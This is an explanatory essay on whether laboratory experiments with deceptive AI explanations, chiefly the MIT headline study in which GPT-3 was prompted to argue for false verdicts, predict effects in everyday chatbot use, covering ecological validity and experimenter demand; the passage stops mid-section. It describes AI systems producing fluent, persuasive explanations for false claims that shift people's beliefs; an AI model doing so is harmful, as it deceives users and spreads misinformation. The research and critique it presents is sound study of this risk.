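# Do laboratory experiments on deceptive AI explanations predict what happens in real use?

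## How experiments on deceptive AI explanations are run

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can produce a reason for an answer as easily as the answer. The reason may be sound, or it may be a fluent case for something false, either because the model made a mistake or because somebody set it up to mislead. Researchers have studied how such explanations affect people's beliefs largely through online experiments, in which they pay participants to judge a series of claims with help from an AI that is deliberately made wrong part of the time. Participants often accept the AI's false answers. These results don't settle whether the same people would do so at home, with a question of their own and a search engine available. How well the experiments predict that depends a good deal on how they work.

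A deceptive explanation argues for a false conclusion and comes from an AI that someone instructed or selected to argue that way. An honest explanation comes from the same kind of system and argues for the true conclusion. Both labels depend only on the conclusion, so an honest explanation can contain a factual error, and a deceptive one can consist of true statements that don't prove its conclusion. Deference means adopting the AI's answer or moving one's belief towards it. For example, someone who goes from "definitely false" to "probably false" after an AI calls a claim true has moved towards the AI's answer without adopting it. Overreliance is deference to the AI when its answer is wrong.

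### Rate, read, rate again

In the basic design, a participant reads a claim and rates how true it seems. The participant then sees an AI's verdict, either alone ("This is false") or with an explanation, and rates the claim again. A shift towards the verdict counts as deference, and as overreliance if the AI was wrong.

The researcher's control over the AI makes this an experiment. In everyday use, a chatbot presumably errs more on obscure or contested questions, so the effect of a wrong answer is difficult to separate from the effect of a hard question. In the laboratory, the researcher prepares two explanations for each claim, one arguing that it is true and one that it is false, and randomly chooses which one a participant reads. Any systematic difference in the second ratings then comes from the AI's message. Another group sees only the verdict, "true" or "false", so the researcher can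 work out how much of the change in ratings comes from the explanation and how much from the verdict alone.

### The MIT headline experiment

In a well-known experiment, a group centred on the MIT Media Lab had 589 people judge news headlines with an AI that was right about half the time (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*).

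The researchers generated all the explanations with GPT-3, the most advanced language model available to them at the time. They gave it a dozen sample explanations from a public fact-checking dataset and had it complete the sentences "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for 40 true and false headlines, which produced five honest and five deceptive explanations per headline. A program ranked these by how close they were in meaning to the headline and how little they repeated words, and the researchers kept the top-ranked ones. After instruction from a professional fact-checker, each author checked every explanation for accuracy and for logical validity, meaning that the explanation, if true, would establish the verdict. After further exclusions to balance the set, 28 headlines remained, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The two kinds did not differ significantly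 in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a preprint on the same data, lists all the headlines, 11 false and 17 true, most of them about American politics or the war in Ukraine. In one false headline, Planned Parenthood announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" on April 2. The honest explanation was that the organisation had announced no such event, while the deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

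The participants came from Prolific, a platform where people take part in studies for money. All were fluent in English and, by their own account, US citizens. Of 596 recruits, 589 passed an initial attention check and went on to the task, which paid $10.82 an hour. The consent notice described the study as an MIT research project on "attitudes towards information and AI systems".

Each participant then rated 20 headlines in random order, using a slider that ran from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, participants saw the AI's feedback and were asked whether they wanted to revise their estimate. The slider for the second rating started at the first rating, so leaving it alone recorded no change. Participants also rated how much they knew about each topic. The researchers randomly assigned 300 participants to see verdicts with explanations and 289 to see verdicts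 alone. Both groups saw a mix of right and wrong verdicts. At the end, participants answered three items from the cognitive reflection test (puzzles whose first, intuitive answer is wrong) and six questions about trust in the AI. Only after that were they told that "some of the feedback from the AI system was simply deceptive".

### What moved, and by how much

Danry and colleagues fitted a linear regression to 11,780 ratings, one for each person and headline. Let T = 1 for a true headline, E = 1 for a participant who saw explanations and D = 1 for a wrong verdict, with each at 0 otherwise. The coefficients in their appendix then give the predicted rating after the AI's feedback:

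rating = 1.68 + 1.94T − 0.07E + 0.71D + 0.22ET − 1.72DT + 0.32DE − 0.72DET

Setting the three switches produces eight averages.

| | Bare verdict | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, AI right | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, AI wrong | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, AI right | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, AI wrong | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The wrong verdict alone produced most of the change in belief. Compared with a correct verdict, a wrong one without an explanation left belief in false headlines 0.71 points higher and belief in true headlines 1.01 points lower. Adding a deceptive explanation moved belief about a quarter of a point further in each direction.

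Danry and colleagues report larger figures for this added effect, 0.32 on false headlines (p = 0.009) and −0.72 on true ones (p = 0.0001), but both are interaction terms. The 0.32 is the amount by which explanations widened the gap between wrong and right verdicts on false headlines, so it includes the small benefit of honest explanations. On true headlines, explanations widened the same gap by 0.40 in the downward direction, and −0.72 is −0.40 minus 0.32. Reading −0.72 as about three quarters of a point on the slider overstates the added effect roughly threefold.

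After wrong verdicts given without an explanation, participants rated true headlines slightly above false ones, 2.61 against 2.39. Deceptive explanations shifted each average by a quarter of a point, which was enough to reverse the order, to 2.36 for true headlines and 2.64 for false ones. The average for false headlines was still below 3, the midpoint of the slider, so participants did not, on average, accept them.

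The claim in the paper's title rests on another analysis, in which Danry and colleagues took only the group that saw explanations and measured how far each rating moved, regardless of direction. On true headlines, ratings moved an average of 0.94 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.54 after an honest one, a difference of 0.40 (p < 0.0001). On false headlines, the averages were 0.68 and 0.39, a difference of 0.29 (p = 0.003). The researchers had not preregistered this comparison in a public plan before collecting the data, so the finding is exploratory. It also measures the size of changes, although the title's "more often" suggests a count.

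A larger problem is that the comparison ignores people's first ratings. The published coefficients imply that these averaged about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.3 for true ones, since an average cannot shift further than the average size of the individual moves. On false headlines, an honest explanation could therefore move the rating by only about one point before reaching the end of the slider, while a deceptive one could move it by about three. Honest explanations moved ratings about 40% of the available distance, and deceptive ones about 23%. On true headlines the order reversed, with about 31% for honest explanations and 41% for deceptive ones. Share of the available distance is only one way to adjust for first ratings, but it is enough to cast doubt on the result for false headlines. The ends of the scale could account for the whole difference between deceptive and honest explanations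 there, whereas the result for true headlines needs some other cause.

Danry and colleagues suggest that the deceptive explanations were more persuasive because of their novelty and emotional content, drawing on research into why false news spreads. Another possibility is that GPT-3's honest explanations were vaguer. For the true headline "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland", the honest explanation was a single short sentence that placed Biden in Poland in March, while the deceptive one denied the visit and said he had met troops in Germany instead. The standard errors allow for variation between headlines, which guards against the influence of a few odd pairs, but they would not correct for honest explanations that were vaguer in general.

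Danry and colleagues also found that, on false headlines, logically invalid deceptive explanations produced less belief than valid ones (a coefficient of −0.35, p = 0.02). On true headlines, validity made no significant difference. They take this as a reason to teach logical reasoning, which seems premature. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so no participant could have seen both a valid and an invalid explanation for the same false claim. In the list printed with the preprint, four false headlines have valid deceptive explanations and seven have invalid ones. Those seven include headlines about the hanging of Dick Cheney at Guantánamo and a Nobel Peace Prize for Anthony Fauci. Participants may have found the claims themselves hard to believe and paid no attention to the logic. According to the text, this analysis covers only the 6,000 ratings made with explanations, but its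 appendix table lists all 11,780 ratings.

Scores on a cognitive reflection test did not significantly change the effect of wrong verdicts, with or without explanations, but the test gave each person only three puzzles and could have missed a modest benefit. Participants who trusted the AI more also deferred more to its wrong verdicts, but trust was not associated with any extra effect of the explanations. Because participants answered the trust questions after the task, their trust may partly have resulted from their deference. People who claimed more knowledge of a topic were, if anything, more open to deceptive explanations of false headlines (an additional 0.18 points per standard deviation of claimed knowledge, p = 0.02).

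### From "just as convincing" to "more often"

An earlier title from the same group described deceptive AI systems as "just as convincing" as honest ones. It belongs to a different experiment. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest*, had 128 people judge 14 headlines before and after reading GPT-3's explanations, under a label that attributed them either to a human fact-checker or to an AI. The label made no significant difference to accuracy or to trust. The outcome was a weighted accuracy score in per cent:

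| | Before the explanation | After an honest one | After a deceptive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 53.1 | 83.9 | 41.7 |
| False headlines | 62.7 | 79.3 | 25.8 |

Averaged over true and false headlines, honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 points and deceptive ones lowered it by about 24. This fits the title well enough, although Danry and colleagues report no direct test of one shift against the other. The shifts were less balanced within each kind of headline. Deceptive explanations moved accuracy more on false headlines, by 37 points against 17. Honest explanations moved it more on true headlines, by 31 points against 11, which is the reverse of the later result. The group's two experiments therefore disagree about true headlines, where the ends of the slider cannot explain the difference between deceptive and honest explanations. The experiments differ in size,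 headlines and outcome measure, and any of these could be responsible.

The larger experiment was reported in three versions. In *deceptive-ai*, a repository of data and code from July 2023, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues give 1,192 participants and report in their summary that explanations can add to the effect of wrong verdicts. The summary does not compare these explanations with honest ones. That comparison and the phrase "more convincing" first appeared in the preprint of August 2024. The preprint's abstract also gives 1,192 participants, because it covers two samples: 589 people who judged headlines and 610 who judged trivia. The preprint's totals are slightly inconsistent, since these samples add up to 1,199. In 2025 the group reported only the headline sample, with unchanged coefficients, and left the trivia results in the appendix tables.

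The trivia results appear in an appendix column but deserve more attention. For statements such as "The Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators," Danry and colleagues found no significant effect of deceptive explanations beyond that of wrong verdicts. The interaction terms were 0.01 for false statements (p = 0.94) and −0.28 for true ones (p = 0.19). Compared with correct verdicts, wrong verdicts given without an explanation raised belief in false trivia by 1.19 points and lowered belief in true trivia by 1.38. These shifts were larger than those for headlines. The researchers suspect that people have little at stake in trivia and so accept a verdict without needing a reason. The added effect of deceptive explanations did not carry over from headlines to trivia, even within one laboratory using the same platform, pay and slider.

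### Where the laboratory and ordinary use part ways

In the introduction to their 2025 paper, Danry and colleagues describe the kind of case that worries them. Someone sees a headline blaming vaccine production for the climate crisis, doubts it, and finds little when searching the web. The person then asks an AI assistant, doubts its answer too, and turns to a public health agency's website, but the assistant disputes what the website says. Very little of this happens in the experiment.

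- Every participant saw the AI's message after every headline. Nobody chose to ask for it, and nobody could question it or answer back.
- The AI came from a university research project, and the invitation to revise came straight after its message. In the debriefing the researchers described the task as one in which people "were asked to collaborate with an AI-system".
- Participants earned an hourly rate. The researchers mention no bonus for correct answers.
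- The headline stood by itself, without an article around it. The researchers mention no rule for or against looking things up.
- Only people who had passed an attention check took part.
- The AI was wrong about half the time, and participants received no account of its errors until the study was over.
- The explanations came from GPT-3, which later experiments have replaced with newer models, and they had survived a selection for quality.

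The appendix contains the stimuli and the regression tables but not the full instructions, so readers cannot tell what participants were told about the AI's accuracy at the start, or whether they were asked to answer without searching. This matters because a person who believes that the AI is a tested fact-checking tool, or that searching is against the rules, has good reason to defer to it.

The conditions also affect the results in different directions. Starting the slider at the first rating makes it easy to leave a belief unchanged, while repeating an invitation to revise twenty times makes it easy to change one. Selecting the explanations probably made the effect stronger than a chatbot's accidental errors would. Danry and colleagues defend the selection by arguing that anyone running a misinformation campaign would select too. That is a fair defence, but it means the result applies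 more to campaigns than to everyday mistakes.

The researchers are fairly cautious about generalizing their findings. At one point they describe the procedure as a simulation of real-life decisions with AI support, but they acknowledge that a controlled setting may miss the complexity of real interactions, and they recommend that future studies use mock social media platforms or news aggregators. They measured only short-term effects. They also expect that the impact could vary with culture, political climate and media literacy, and they leave open whether deceptive explanations written by humans would work in the same way. MIT Media Lab's summary for general readers, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), adds that the sample was limited to US citizens fluent in English.

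Five features of the experiment seem most important for its ecological validity, which is how well its conditions and the behaviour in it represent the setting it is meant to inform. They are the AI's role as an assistant backed by the experimenter's authority, pay that does not depend on being right, access to other sources, attention checks, and what participants hear about the AI's reliability.

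## What ecological validity means and what a laboratory result can support

The headline experiment differs from ordinary chatbot use in far more than five ways. The participants also moved a slider, judged twenty claims in a row and knew that researchers would read their answers. Some of these differences may change how people respond to a false explanation, and others probably don't. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about how to tell which differences matter. Much of that argument has been about "ecological validity", a term whose meaning changed during the debate.

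### Brunswik's cues and situations

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" for something narrower than its present use. People can't directly observe much of what they want to know, so they infer it from cues. The ecological validity of a cue is its correlation with the fact it points to. In *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) explain this with the example of a judge deciding on bail, who has to use cues such as the defendant's ties to the community to predict whether the defendant will abscond. If defendants with weak ties abscond much more often than others, weak ties are a highly valid cue, even if no judge notices them. Ecological validity in this sense is a property of cues, so an experiment can't have it.

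The older meaning of ecological validity is useful for experiments with AI, because an AI's verdict is a cue to whether a claim is true. If an assistant judges equal numbers of true and false claims and gets 95% of each kind right, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.90. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, where the AI was right about half the time, the correlation was close to zero. A person who accepted every verdict would be wrong on one claim in twenty with the first AI and on about half of them with the second. A habit of accepting the AI's verdicts can therefore serve people well in everyday use and look like gullibility in the laboratory, even if they are equally likely to accept any particular wrong answer in both settings.

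Brunswik's other idea was that researchers may generalize only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled, as Hammond (1998) puts it in *Representative Design*. Psychologists had long accepted this rule for people but ignored it for the situations they put those people in, which Brunswik called a double standard. Hammond, his former student, gives the example of studies on how well people judge one another's character. Researchers would have fifty to several hundred judges assess the same person, then draw conclusions about judging people in general, even though they had sampled only one person to be judged.

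To show the alternative, Brunswik had an experimenter follow a student through her daily routine over four weeks. At random moments, the experimenter asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at. This produced 180 situations taken from her life rather than designed by a psychologist. Brunswik called this approach representative design.

By this standard, the headline experiment had a large sample of people but only 28 carefully selected headlines and one AI in one interface. Related research has similar limits. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accept an AI's correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Twenty used novices, and in seven the researchers simulated the AI.

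The choice of situations can create a finding or make it disappear. Psychologists used to report that people are overconfident about general knowledge, such as which of two cities is larger. In a 1991 experiment that Dhami and colleagues describe, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting gave people one set of questions that researchers had selected and another that paired German cities at random. On the selected questions, average confidence was 66.7% and accuracy was 52.9%, a gap of 13.8 points. On the random pairs, confidence was 70.8% and accuracy was 71.7%. Gigerenzer and his co-authors suggested that people rely on cues that usually work, and that selected questions contain too many cases where those cues fail. Selected questions also tend to be harder, which could also explain the pattern, but a later review of 130 data sets by another group found that the difference remained after accounting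 for difficulty. An experimenter who makes an AI wrong half the time is also choosing cases in which a usually good cue fails.

Representative sampling doesn't always matter this much. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared how people weigh information in representative and unrepresentative cases. The researchers reported a difference in six and none in the other three. In one of the six, business students choosing cars gave two pieces of information different weights in the two conditions, yet both sets of weights predicted their later choices equally well. An unrepresentative experiment can therefore give a somewhat wrong picture of how people decide and still predict what they choose.

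It is also difficult to do. Dhami and colleagues examined 42 studies in which researchers who cited Brunswik's tradition had made up cases for people to judge. In 33 of these, the researchers combined every level of one feature with every level of the others. Brunswik objected to this practice because it produces combinations that seldom or never occur. A deeper difficulty is that researchers must define a population of situations before they can sample from it at random. Brunswik admitted that he had not defined this population precisely in his own study of the student.

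### A term that needs a target

In the 1970s psychologists began using "ecological validity" to mean the realism of an experiment, which is now its usual meaning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ecological Validity* defines it as the degree to which a research context is indicative of, or generalizes to, real-world environments. That definition conflates whether a study resembles another setting with whether its results hold there.

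Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, argue that the term means very little in this form, because people who use it rarely name the setting they mean. They trace the problem to an 1899 dispute between Edward Thorndike and Wesley Mills. Thorndike had studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that they could open from inside, and Mills objected that cats in small enclosures would not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without identifying anything concrete that was wrong with them. Holleman and colleagues think this reply also applies to much criticism of laboratories today. There is no single "real world" for an experiment to resemble. In their own field, which studies where people look when they are with others, they want researchers to say "cake-baking attention" or "waiting-room attention" instead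 of "real-world attention".

Their demand applies here because "real use" of AI explanations covers several settings. Someone may ask a chatbot a question and get an accidental error. Someone may ask a chatbot that a third party has set up to promote a falsehood. Or a social media platform may attach an AI's verdict to a post for users who never asked for one. The headline experiment's layout is closest to the third setting, because an unrequested verdict appeared under a headline, but its selection of persuasive falsehoods is closer to the second. The experiment has least in common with the first setting, which is probably what most people picture when they read about it. In that everyday setting, a person brings their own question to a general-purpose chatbot, earns nothing for answering it, and can consult other sources.

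After naming the target, researchers still have to decide which differences from the laboratory matter, because any two settings differ in countless ways. Hammond advises concentrating on the variables that are important according to a theory, meaning that ignoring them would produce a critically different result. Access to a search engine could well be one of these variables, but the colour of the slider is unlikely to be.

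Once researchers have chosen a target, they can judge how well a study's conditions and behaviour represent it, and the same experiment can have more ecological validity for one setting than for another. External validity is whether a causal effect holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that sets out 33 guidelines for experiments on how AI affects people, takes this definition from a standard textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell. A study can have one kind of validity without the other. An experiment with a slider and a list of headlines does not resemble a conversation with a chatbot, but its result may still hold there if none of the differences affect it. A faithful copy of one chatbot, tested on American students, may give a result that does not hold for the next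 model or in another country.

Both differ from surface realism (also called mundane realism), which is how much a study looks like everyday life. A mock news feed with familiar logos and a like button has high surface realism. Psychological realism is whether people think and feel in the study as they would in the target setting. The same feed has low psychological realism if participants treat it as a reading test instead of using it as they would on their phones. In *External Validity Is More Than Skin Deep*, Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982) similarly argue that whether the result of an aggression experiment generalizes depends on the meaning participants give to the situation and their own actions, not on the experiment's mundane realism.

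### Existence, size and ranking

Some psychologists think the demand for realism is misplaced. Douglas Mook argued in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that researchers often don't intend to generalize from the laboratory to everyday life. They may be testing a theory that predicts what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can occur even if it rarely does. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983), in *Beyond External Validity*, also gave external validity less weight when the aim is to test a theory. Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, added that imitating the phenomenon being studied may be counterproductive. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether novelty makes explanations persuasive needs explanations that differ only in novelty, and ordinary explanations seldom do.

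This defence works well for experiments on deceptive explanations when the claim is only that an effect exists. If a deceptive explanation shifts beliefs further than the same wrong verdict alone in one properly randomized experiment, then such explanations can have this effect, however odd the setting. But this shows little, since few people doubted that a fluent false argument can mislead somebody. An existence result is more informative when a serious theory rules out the effect, or when even rare cases would do great harm.

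A claim about the size of an effect, such as that deceptive explanations mislead 60% of people or raise belief by a quarter of a point, requires by contrast an experiment that is realistic in the features that affect that size. These can include the people, the topics, the AI and the situation. The effect in real use also depends on how often people encounter deceptive explanations. Experiments of this kind usually can't measure that because they use forced exposure, meaning that every participant must see the AI's message, whether or not they would have sought it. They measure how many people accept a deceptive explanation once they see it. To take invented figures, if 60% of people accepted the deceptive explanations they saw and one chatbot answer in a thousand contained one, people would accept deceptive explanations in 6 of every 10,000 answers.

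A ranking claim is that deceptive explanations influence people more than honest ones, or less. It can be correct even if the effect sizes are wrong, for example if the laboratory figures for both kinds of explanation are twice too high. But the ranking carries over to the target setting only if the differences between that setting and the laboratory don't affect the two kinds so unequally that their order reverses. It also requires a fair sample of explanations. A study of 28 headlines compares only 28 pairs of explanations, and Brunswik would have asked how the researchers chose them.

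Mook also argues that artificial conditions can strengthen a generalization. Suppose researchers warned participants that half of the AI's explanations were lies, and many participants believed the lies anyway. Ordinary use comes with no such warning, so the result would be more worrying there. This reasoning holds only if the warning makes people more careful, rather than confusing them or making them guess.

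Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, defend the laboratory by asking readers to imagine chemistry without test tubes. The comparison is fair for discovering principles but less reassuring for predicting the size of an effect, because chemists know how temperature and pressure alter a reaction and can correct for them outside the laboratory. Researchers who study AI explanations have no comparable way to correct for paying participants by the hour or leaving them without a search engine. Danry and colleagues also wanted to show more than that an effect can occur, since they drew lessons for misinformation campaigns and education.

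### The missing premise

The usual objection to a laboratory finding on AI explanations goes like this:

1. Researchers found the effect under laboratory conditions.
2. Real use differs from those conditions in some feature. For instance, people can look things up.
3. Therefore the effect does not occur in real use.

The first two statements can be true and the third false, because the argument also needs the premise that the differing feature changes the effect. Any two occasions of chatbot use differ in some way, so without this premise, researchers could not use observations of a person on Monday to draw conclusions about the same person on Tuesday.

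The extra premise a critic needs depends on the claim being criticized. If the claim is that an effect exists, the feature would have to eliminate the effect in real use, and even then the finding that it can occur would stand. If the claim is about the size of the effect, the feature has to change that size appreciably. If the claim is that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, the feature has to weaken the deceptive ones more, and by enough to close the gap. For example, a critic who shows that people at home check some of what a chatbot tells them has a good argument about size. To show whether deceptive explanations are still more persuasive, the critic would also need to find out which claims people check and what they do after checking.

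People who generalize from the laboratory also rely on an unstated premise, that none of the differences change the effect enough to matter. Neither side can treat its premise as the default. Berkowitz and Donnerstein treat whether laboratory results carry over as an empirical question, which seems right. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes the missing premise in its definition of "ecological invalidity", which applies only when a study's environment differs from the deployment setting in ways that affect how participants interact with the AI.

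The most direct way to test the premise is to vary the feature at random within an experiment. Researchers can pay half of the participants for correct answers, or let half of them search, and compare the groups. This isolates the feature well, but it is open to Brunswik's objection to separating things that occur together. In ordinary life, a person who cares about the answer usually has a browser too. Paying participants for accuracy may have little effect if they have no way to find the right answer, and letting them search may have little effect if they have no reason to. An experimenter who changed one at a time could find two small effects and wrongly conclude that changing both would also have a small effect.

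### Why levels say little about differences

The size of a difference can change without changing which condition ranks higher, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in the laboratory 60% of people adopt the AI's answer after a deceptive explanation and 50% do so after an honest one, a difference of 10 percentage points. These figures measure whether people adopt the answer, not how much their beliefs change. Suppose also that some feature of real use makes people less deferential to the AI.

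| | Deceptive | Honest | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 60% | 50% | +10 points | 55% |
| Feature removes 30 points from both | 30% | 20% | +10 points | 25% |
| Feature halves both | 30% | 25% | +5 points | 27.5% |
| Feature removes 30 points from deceptive only | 30% | 50% | −20 points | 40% |

All three versions of the feature reduce acceptance of deceptive explanations from 60% to 30%, so a researcher who measured only overreliance would see the same large improvement in each case. But the difference stays at 10 points in the first version, shrinks to 5 in the second and reverses in the third.

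Each row would result from different behavior. Both figures would fall by 30 points if 30% of participants had accepted anything the AI told them in the laboratory because a researcher had supplied it, but accepted nothing from it at home. Both would halve if half of all users, regardless of what the explanation said, never read it and kept their own view. Acceptance would fall only for deceptive explanations only if people could tell false conclusions from true ones, by checking them or in some other way.

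The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let *d* and *h* be the laboratory acceptance rates for deceptive and honest explanations, and let the feature change them by Δ*d* and Δ*h*. Then

new difference = (*d* − *h*) + (Δ*d* − Δ*h*)

change in average deference = (Δ*d* + Δ*h*) / 2

where the average gives both kinds of explanation equal weight. The average depends on the sum of the two changes, while the difference depends on how far apart they are. Knowing the sum of two numbers does not reveal the gap between them. A finding that payment, warnings or search reduce deference by so many points therefore says nothing by itself about whether deceptive explanations keep their advantage. The one exception is at the extremes. If average acceptance fell to 5%, the difference could be at most 10 points, because neither rate can go below zero.

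How much the advantage of deception changes also depends on whether it is measured in points or as a ratio. In the laboratory row, people accept deceptive explanations 1.2 times as often as honest ones. Subtracting 30 points from both rates raises the ratio to 1.5 but leaves the difference in points the same. Halving both rates keeps the ratio at 1.2 but halves the difference. Two researchers with the same data but different measures could therefore disagree about whether the feature had changed the advantage, though they would still agree on which kind of explanation people accepted more often.

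### Too high or too low

There are several reasons to think that laboratory experiments overestimate deference to AI. A university or company supplies the AI, which suggests that somebody has vetted it, and repeated invitations to revise an answer may suggest that a cooperative participant would do so. Such cues about what the researchers expect are known as demand characteristics. Participants usually lose nothing by being wrong, so agreeing is the quickest way to finish the task. They may not be allowed to look anything up, or may assume that they aren't, and the claims often concern matters on which they have no settled view. Forced exposure and the selection of persuasive explanations also increase deference. Each of these conditions gives the AI an advantage that it would lack with a user who had a personal stake in the question, knew something about the subject and could easily look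 things up.

Laboratory experiments may underestimate how much deceptive explanations mislead people in real use, because a short experiment leaves a lot out. People who know they are in a study may be on the lookout for tricks, especially when the AI is wrong half the time. Attention checks exclude careless participants, who may be the easiest to mislead. Participants commit to a rating before they see the AI's view, whereas people at home often ask because they have no answer yet. The laboratory AI typically delivers one fixed message, but a chatbot in ordinary use can answer objections and adapt to what the user has said, and the user may already trust it after months of good advice. Users are free to check its claims, but those who are tired or busy are unlikely to, and most everyday questions don't seem important enough to check. Experiments with older models may also understate the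 effect of current ones, which are more fluent.

Almost everything in these two cases concerns how much people defer. An experimenter's authority or months of earned trust could raise acceptance of honest and deceptive explanations equally. Access to other sources seems most likely to affect the two unequally, because those sources will more often support a true conclusion than a false one.

### Stating the scope of a result

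*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a practical way to keep these claims separate. Under its guidelines, researchers should define their target population, distinguish it from the sample they recruited, and state when others should not extrapolate from the findings. The paper also includes a template for reporting a result, which covers the population and task, the AI condition, the effect size and confidence interval, the human outcome, the comparison, and the study period. The template ends with a statement that generalizing beyond this scope requires more evidence.

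In that form, one finding of the headline experiment would read roughly as follows. Among US adults on Prolific who judged headlines in a single session, adding a deceptive GPT-3 explanation to a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, compared with a wrong verdict alone. The full statement would also give a confidence interval. This claim is much narrower and easier to defend than the claim that deceptive AI systems are more convincing than honest ones.

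The guidelines are a proposal, and when they were published, nobody had tested whether following them improves research. Filling in a template can't show which features of a setting matter. Their most useful advice on that question is to test directly whether an effect differs between groups, as an interaction, and to expect to need about four times the sample that a main effect requires. An experiment just large enough to show that payment reduces deference may be much too small to show whether payment reduces it more for deceptive explanations than for honest ones.

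## The assistant role and the experimenter's authority

Danry and colleagues told participants that they were taking part in an MIT research project, and invited them to revise their rating after each of the AI's verdicts. Participants who changed their rating may have found the explanation convincing. They may also have wanted to please the researchers, or trusted the AI because the researchers had supplied it.

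### Pleasing the researcher and trusting the tool

People who know they are in a study may try to work out what the researcher wants and then do it. In 1962 the psychiatrist Martin Orne used the term demand characteristics for the cues they go by. Economists call the resulting change in behaviour an experimenter demand effect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) devised a way to bound its size. They note that Orne's term is broader, since it also covers the effect of being observed and the way a setting shapes people's understanding of the task. They leave open why participants comply, which could be out of altruism, conformity, a misguided wish to help science or the hope of something in return.

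Participants can also trust the tool because the researcher chose to show it to them. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on people expecting one another to say things that are relevant and true. A participant can extend this expectation to whatever the researcher puts on the screen. If an AI's verdict appears under a headline, presumably somebody put it there because it helps. This is a sensible conclusion about the tool rather than an attempt to please anyone, and it is wrong only because the researcher arranged for the AI to mislead participants.

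Compliance and this kind of borrowed trust usually affect deference in the same way, but they can have opposite effects. Suppose a researcher says that the AI is a free model nobody has tested, and that the team hopes people will use its answers. Participants who want to please the researcher should defer to the AI more, while those who rely on the researcher's judgment of the tool should defer less, because the researcher has declined to vouch for it. If the researcher instead describes the AI as a carefully tested fact-checker and hopes that people will think for themselves, both predictions reverse.

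Someone who trusted the tool now believes the false claim and might repeat it to a friend that evening, whereas someone who moved a slider to be helpful has no reason to.

### The argument from authority

The argument that the experimenter's authority inflates deference has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In the experiments, a researcher supplies the AI and asks people to consider its answers.
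2. Participants conclude that the researcher wants them to use the answers, or that the answers are worth using.
3. Either conclusion makes them accept more of the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.
4. In ordinary use, nobody lends the AI comparable authority.
5. Therefore people defer to a wrong AI more in the experiments than they would in ordinary use.

The first premise describes the design. The second and third are plausible, and Danry and colleagues come close to endorsing them. Among other explanations for why cognitive reflection scores made no difference, they suggest that people deferred to an AI "framed as a fact-checking system", possibly because they saw such systems as authoritative. But they did not vary how they framed the AI, so this remains an interpretation of a null result.

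The fourth premise is the weakest, because AI systems outside the laboratory also come with somebody's endorsement. An employer installs an assistant on every work computer, a phone maker builds one into the phone, and a familiar search engine puts an AI's answer above the links. People can reasonably infer that these companies wouldn't distribute a tool that lies. De Quidt and colleagues make a related point about experiments on pay. Workers may respond to an incentive partly because they sense what their employer wants, so a researcher who stands in for the employer may reproduce part of the real situation instead of distorting it.

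This reply is more convincing for borrowed trust than for compliance. A phone maker's brand can make an assistant seem reliable, but the phone maker isn't checking whether the user agrees with the assistant. An employer may be checking, and has more power over an employee than a researcher has over an online participant. The experiments may therefore fairly reflect, or even understate, how much staff defer to an assistant their manager expects them to use. They probably overstate compliance when someone asks a chatbot a question in private. Neither influence is present to much degree when an anonymous social media account posts AI-written arguments.

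Even where the conclusion holds, it concerns the level of deference. The deceptive-honest difference changes only if the wish to please adds more to the effect of one kind of explanation than to the other. This probably happened in the headline experiment, even though participants did not know which explanations were deceptive, because the slider left more room to move towards deceptive verdicts. First ratings averaged about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.3 for true ones. Suppose that participants moved a tenth of the remaining distance towards every verdict just to be obliging. On false headlines, they would move 0.1 points after an honest explanation and 0.3 after a deceptive one. On true headlines, they would move 0.17 and 0.23.

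The hypothetical tenth would therefore produce a difference of 0.2 points on false headlines, where Danry and colleagues measured 0.29, and 0.06 on true headlines, where they measured 0.40. Indiscriminate politeness could make deceptive explanations look more persuasive because they more often contradict what people already think, but it would explain little of the result for true headlines.

### How much people do to please a researcher

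De Quidt and colleagues measured how much participants would comply with an experimenter's wishes by telling them what those wishes were. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, they used eleven standard tasks from economics, such as dividing money with a stranger, making a risky investment and pressing two keys repeatedly for ten minutes. The researchers told some participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. In a stronger version, they asked for more or for less in a sentence that began "You will do us a favor if you".

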